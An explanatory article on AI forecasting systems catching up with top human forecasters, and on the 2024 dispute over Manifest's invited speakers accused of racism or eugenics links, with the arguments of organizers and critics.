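If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the right answer about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, and a score of −0.26 would mean 99.7%. Scores in the early seasons don't show a steady trend, partly because the teams varied. Metaculus noted at the time that the bot "team" in late 2024 was a single bot. But the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large for changes in the teams to explain.

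The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. The best people still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the spring, nine of them did, according to Metaculus. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 summer entrants together scored −12.08.

A second comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the first AI to do so. The main weakness is that the superforecasters last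 made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Before the July results, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the best AI had a worse Brier score than the superforecasters on market questions, about 0.059 against 0.039. Cassi's result has since made that argument out of date. The firm's reply, *Not So Fast*, makes the better argument that some of the "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data, which suits AI. However, this doesn't explain the Metaculus results, where the questions included politics, law and geopolitics and the people were forecasting at the same time as the bots.

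De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August, AI agents also held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The best AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

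They are also much quicker. Alexander asked one for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites and answered 7% after five minutes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. He thinks general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

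Alexander's first open question is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Hanson, Chen and Kelvin Santos led a session on conditional prediction markets in 2024. Hanson has long wanted governments and companies to use these markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, whether people or AI make them, because nobody can check what would have happened if the other party had won.

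## The 2024 dispute over invited speakers

Austin Chen chose most of Manifest's featured guests because he liked their work. In his notes for Manifold, he recalled that for the first festival he invited people from a "huge list" of those whose writing he read obsessively. He also spent about a day going through his personal contacts for people who ought to meet one another, even if they knew nothing about forecasting.

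In 2024 he invited about 40 of the roughly 60 featured guests himself. He explained in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024) that he wanted notable people who had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival, and would be enjoyable for attendees to hear. His co-organizer Saul Munn liked inviting accomplished people from unrelated fields, because a prediction market is useless without something to predict. The organizers listed the guests on the website to attract other attendees.

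### Objections before June 2024

The first known objection came three weeks before the 2023 festival, when a speaker withdrew because Chen had invited Richard Hanania, a conservative commentator. The previous month, HuffPost had reported that Hanania wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Hanania admitted that his old posts had "encouraged racism, misogyny, misanthropy, trolling" and said he no longer held those views.

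Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) is Chen's public reply to the speaker. His main reason for the invitation was that Hanania had supported prediction markets and run a forecasting tournament with Manifold, behaving courteously throughout. Chen also believed in second chances and thought that a company hosting bets between people who disagree should run its conference on the same principle. He urged the speaker to come anyway, asking them to imagine a festival where the only speakers were those who agreed with Hanania, which was a real risk that the invitation had slightly increased.

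Hanania came to the festival. One commenter later recalled that a planned debate between him and the streamer Destiny fell through because of political pressure.

In March 2024, a reader of the second festival's announcement on the EA Forum asked why Simone and Malcolm Collins were good speakers. The Collinses are pronatalists, meaning they want people to have more children. Chen replied that they had written a book on forms of governance, which suited the festival's interest in futarchy, and that he believed their education charity used prediction markets to forecast how its students would do. Another reader objected to giving a platform to people with a reputation for supporting eugenics. Munn asked whether the worry was about their reputation or their supporting eugenics in some harmful way.

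The first reader then listed titles from the couple's YouTube channel, including "Starship troopers prove leftist ideology is evil". Munn hadn't seen the channel and said the titles weren't encouraging. He had spent a minute or two on the Collinses' work and had relied on Chen and Rachel Weinberg to judge it. But he had found the couple friendly, and their panel had been one of the highest rated in 2023. He offered to discuss any of the invitations on a call and publish the notes. The Collinses stayed on the list.

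### The Guardian article and the replies

On 16 June 2024, a week after the second festival ended, the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about Lightcone, which operated the venue, and the people who had spoken there. The article covered both Manifest's guest list and a lawsuit over money that Lightcone had received from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed in 2022.

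The next day, an attendee using the name Maniano posted a first-hand account on the EA Forum, *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024). The post has a second heading, *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). Other users objected that one hostile article didn't make a festival controversial, and Maniano offered to change the title. Chen's own post followed within about two days. On 19 June the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog called the Guardian article a smear, and an attendee defended the festival in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024).

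In the article, Wilson and Winston wrongly called Manifund, which gives out grants, a prediction market. They also misdescribed the ownership of the company that holds the Lighthaven property. According to Quillette, the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections.

The claim about FTX is harder to judge. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange alleged in court that its foundation had wired two payments of $500,000 towards the deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka denied that any FTX money went into the purchase, and said he never received the reporters' request for comment. The reporters could cite a court document, but it gave only one side of a lawsuit. One EA Forum user complained that even the corrected article didn't mention Habryka's denial until the tenth paragraph.

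None of these errors concerned the guests' records. The table lists what Wilson and Winston reported about five of the guests alongside Chen's account of why they were there.

| Guest | What the Guardian reported | Chen's account of the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Hanania | A "rightwing writer" who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym | He backed prediction markets and wrote to the CFTC in Kalshi's defence |
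| Jonathan Anomaly | A "eugenicist" who wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics" | His talk on embryo screening had impressed Chen |
| Brian Chau | A history of racist and sexist commentary online, according to an earlier report | Chen wanted him to debate Holly Elmore about AI |
| Razib Khan | Lost a New York Times contract after a report on his contributions to Taki's Magazine and the anti-immigrant site VDare | Stephen Grugett of Manifold invited him |
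| Stephen Hsu | Resigned as a university vice-president after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism | Grugett invited him |

The reporters also called Robin Hanson "misogynistic", which Maniano thought a bit unfair. Chen told readers to blame him for the invitations, not Weinberg, Munn or Lighthaven. Heicklen doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the dispute.

### On the stage and off it

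Anomaly's subject was polygenic screening. Most human traits depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect. A laboratory can add up those effects for an embryo and estimate its chance of developing a disease, or its likely height or intelligence. Parents using IVF can use these estimates to choose between embryos. Quillette objected that many readers associate "eugenicist" with forced sterilization, while Anomaly means choices like these. The objection is only partly fair, since the word came from the title of his own paper and the reporters mentioned that he wanted "non-coercive" eugenics.

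The writer Tracing Woodgrains, a featured guest, went to many of the disputed sessions. He found Anomaly's talk compelling and described Khan's as fascinating speculation about the future of biology. He saw no speaker being edgy for the sake of it.

Maniano's complaint was mostly about what happened between sessions. Some attendees were interested in "human biodiversity", or HBD, their name for the idea that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Maniano and other critics call it scientific racism. According to *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, these attendees tested each new acquaintance, perhaps by mentioning an interest in "demographics" or using an offensive word, to find out how much they could say, and the talk got worse after midnight. Curtis Yarvin, a writer whom Maniano describes as anti-democracy, didn't attend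 Manifest but held an afterparty at his house, and many of the same people went.

Maniano also thought the guest list had attracted this crowd. The post omits names and quotations for most of the conversations because Maniano feared being identified, so outsiders can't check them. But Maniano enjoyed the festival, found people "extremely friendly" and would probably go again, which makes the account more believable than one from someone who hated everything. The account is also compatible with what Woodgrains saw, since the two mostly described different parts of the weekend.

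Maniano retreated on one point, the post's use of a genetics speaker as an example of the wrong person for the subject. After readers identified the speaker, Maniano expressed regret and said this speaker's presence was much easier to justify than some of the others'.

### How much of the festival was in dispute?

Chen first argued that most of Manifest had nothing to do with the controversy. He published Saturday's schedule and all 57 featured names, and invited readers to judge for themselves. He then explained seven of the invitations, those of the five people in the table and the two Collinses, which made up 12% of the list. Maniano counted eight guests with links to eugenics or HBD across LessOnline and Manifest, not including Hsu. That is about 11% of the slightly more than 70 speakers invited to the two events and the camp. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on the share of such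 guests but disagreed about whether it was small. One in eight is a small part of a programme, but far more than you would find at most forecasting conferences.

Chen also pointed out that attendees gave the festival an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it to a friend. In the comments, he added that 234 of about 600 people had filled in the form, and that 15 of those 234 (6%) had named the other people, the "edgy" people or the demographics as the worst thing about the weekend.

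These figures are good evidence that most attendees had a good time, but much weaker evidence about the complaint. Anyone who stayed away because of the guest list didn't get a form. The form also asked for the worst thing about the festival, so someone who had one unpleasant conversation and long waits for a toilet might well have written about the toilets. Maniano also filled in the form and, as far as they could remember, didn't mention racism. They suggested asking attendees directly about bigotry.

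Chen said the organizers took safety seriously and had two community contacts, guards at the entrance and a list of people they wouldn't admit. Maniano doubted that somebody upset by a guest would report it to the people who had invited the guest, and proposed an anonymous form. Chen thought that might make sense.

### What an invitation means

Anyone could buy a ticket to Manifest, so the organizers had little control over most attendees. Habryka accepted that critics could question the choice of speakers, but thought it unfair to blame Manifold for a few ticket holders among 600.

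Several critics agreed, and used the same distinction against the organizers. The critics would have let Hanania buy a ticket, but they didn't want Manifest to advertise him. One called featured status a way of announcing that "we think this person is cool". Featured guests also had a badge in a different colour and a place at a special dinner, and most of them got in free. Between 10 and 15 of them received help with travel or housing, though Hanania did not.

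Another commenter pointed out that some of the 57 people Chen had called speakers, including Hanania, hadn't given a talk. Chen apologized for the loose wording but didn't think the distinction mattered much. However, the distinction weakens his case for Hanania, because a talk gives the audience something in return for the publicity. Without one, the organizers were mainly advertising his attendance.

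A related argument was that you should judge a line-up as a whole. One commenter thought that seeing Hanania among forecasters would feel quite different from seeing him among several people with links to white nationalism or eugenics. Chen had defended his guests one at a time, and each reason is understandable by itself, but somebody also has to consider whether the seven decisions together change who wants to come.

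A couple of months before the festival, the organizers Chen, Weinberg and Munn discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen decided to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", such as the AI researcher Katja Grace and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He later thought he could have done more.

Critics replied that this misunderstood the problem. If 10 out of 100 guests put people off, adding 25 kind ones lowers the share from 10% to 8%, but the same 10 people are still there. That helps someone who minds the general atmosphere, but not someone who doesn't want to share a dinner table with a particular guest, or whose friends will think less of them for going.

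Organizers can also balance a program by having guests debate each other. Chau debated Elmore, and Habryka thought people from opposing camps deserve something like "diplomatic immunity" when they come to negotiate. A debate needs both sides, which is a good reason to invite someone you dislike. But Chen volunteered that he had invited Chau before proposing the debate and would have wanted to hear him anyway. Chau also gave a talk on the economics of envy. The debate was about AI, so it didn't test the views on race and sex that critics had objected to, and Hanania didn't debate anyone in 2024.

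### Open inquiry and the people who stayed away

Many defenders thought Manifest was interesting because its organizers didn't screen people for their opinions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who attended LessOnline but not Manifest, argued on the EA Forum that a community that excludes people for breaking taboos will also lose its most original thinkers, since the same habit of mind leads people to break taboos and to think originally. He added that taboos tend to grow, because appealing to one is an easy way to win an argument. Bentham's Bulldog argued that anyone who thinks hard about morality ends up with some conclusions that sound terrible, and that past generations were wrong about many things they considered obvious.

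A reader answered that Hanania's critics were objecting to things he had chosen to post, repeatedly, after people had told him why they were offensive, and not to an awkward conclusion that somebody had forced out of him in a philosophical argument. A long record of insults is a better guide to how a person will treat others than where their principles lead in a strange case.

Ben Millwood argued in the comments on *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* that "controversial" was the wrong word. He said people disagree fiercely about nuclear power and quantum mechanics, yet nobody minds sitting next to someone who holds the other view. He distinguished these beliefs from "exclusionary" ones, which hurt people or shut them out of the discussion. Another commenter replied that any belief will put somebody off, and that some environmentalists would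 refuse to attend a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker. Millwood answered that racist beliefs are about the people in the room. His distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. For example, a talk on embryo screening is about parents' choices, but some people would still feel that it was about them.

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, was the clearest example of someone the guest list kept away. He wanted to talk about forecasting and thought Manifest would want him there, but he wouldn't attend because of guests like Hanania. Woodgrains replied that he valued his conversations with Hanania, who argues for prediction markets and animal welfare to a right-wing audience that seldom hears about them. He preferred that Wildeford stay away if Wildeford would come only on the condition that Hanania didn't. The organizers therefore had to exclude somebody,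 either by not inviting guests like Hanania or by inviting them and putting off people like Wildeford.

Both sides made mistakes about what Hanania had said. Wildeford first claimed that Hanania thought using they/them pronouns was worse than genocide. Others read Hanania's essay and found that he had called his own priorities "deranged" because pronouns made him angrier than genocide did. Wildeford apologized for the misreading but still wanted nothing to do with Hanania.

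In 2023, after prosecutors charged Daniel Penny, a white man, over the death of Jordan Neely, a homeless Black man, on the New York subway, Hanania tweeted that "these people are animals", whether they harass people in subways or walk around in suits. Critics took him to mean Black people. One commenter asked him about it, and reported in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* that he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them. "Yes, I know how it looks," he added. Some readers believed him, but others noted that he had left the tweet up and suspected him of being deliberately ambiguous.

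Isa, a Black attendee, wrote in one of the thread's most popular comments that she had nearly stayed home because of Hanania. She walked past someone asking him why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". She still had a good time, and many of the "edgy" people were very nice to her. But she thought she was more tolerant of this than many reasonable people, and she asked the others not to treat those people's reaction as a lack of curiosity.

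Chen also worried about losing such people. He called the danger "evaporative cooling", after the way a liquid cools as its hottest molecules escape. If 10 people in a group of 100 are provocative, and 20 of the others leave because they find that too many, the provocative share rises from 10% to 12.5%. If that drives out another 20, the share reaches almost 17%. The group becomes more extreme even though none of its members have changed. This is the best argument against judging Manifest only by how much its attendees enjoy it, because the average score could stay at 9.0 the whole time.

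For many people on the EA Forum, the dispute was about more than Manifest itself. *Responses to Manifest are not about Manifest* said that Hanania's critics feared a broader trend, including minorities feeling unwelcome in effective altruism. Chen estimated that only 15–25% of attendees belonged to the movement, and no effective altruist funder had sponsored the event. Maniano wanted effective altruists to demand that rationalists stop hosting guests like Hanania, or else to keep more distance from rationalists. Habryka said he would want something valuable in return for giving up the freedom to invite such guests.

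### After 2024

Chen discussed the dispute again in April 2025, in the podcast episode *Austin Chen on Winning, Risk-Taking, and FTX* (2025). He thought the choice of speakers had probably led some people who wanted to argue about race to decide that the conference was for them. He was still worried about evaporative cooling. When a listener criticized the interview, he replied that he knew almost nothing about HBD and had invited each guest to talk about something else. He was open to the criticism that he should have looked into the likely effects, but said he had a lot to manage.

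Hanson was the only main guest on the 2025 home page whom the Guardian had criticized by name for his views on women. A longer list, headed "Plus good odds on", included Hanania, Hsu and the pseudonymous writer Cremieux. The names had no prices beside them, so the list doesn't establish who came. Anomaly, Chau, Khan and the Collinses weren't on the page. The organizers gave no reason, and the guests may have been busy.

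The organizers said their 2026 promises about curated attendees and community guidelines reflected what attendees had told them they valued, along with easier scheduling. They didn't mention the dispute or explain how they would choose speakers, but they asked readers to suggest some.
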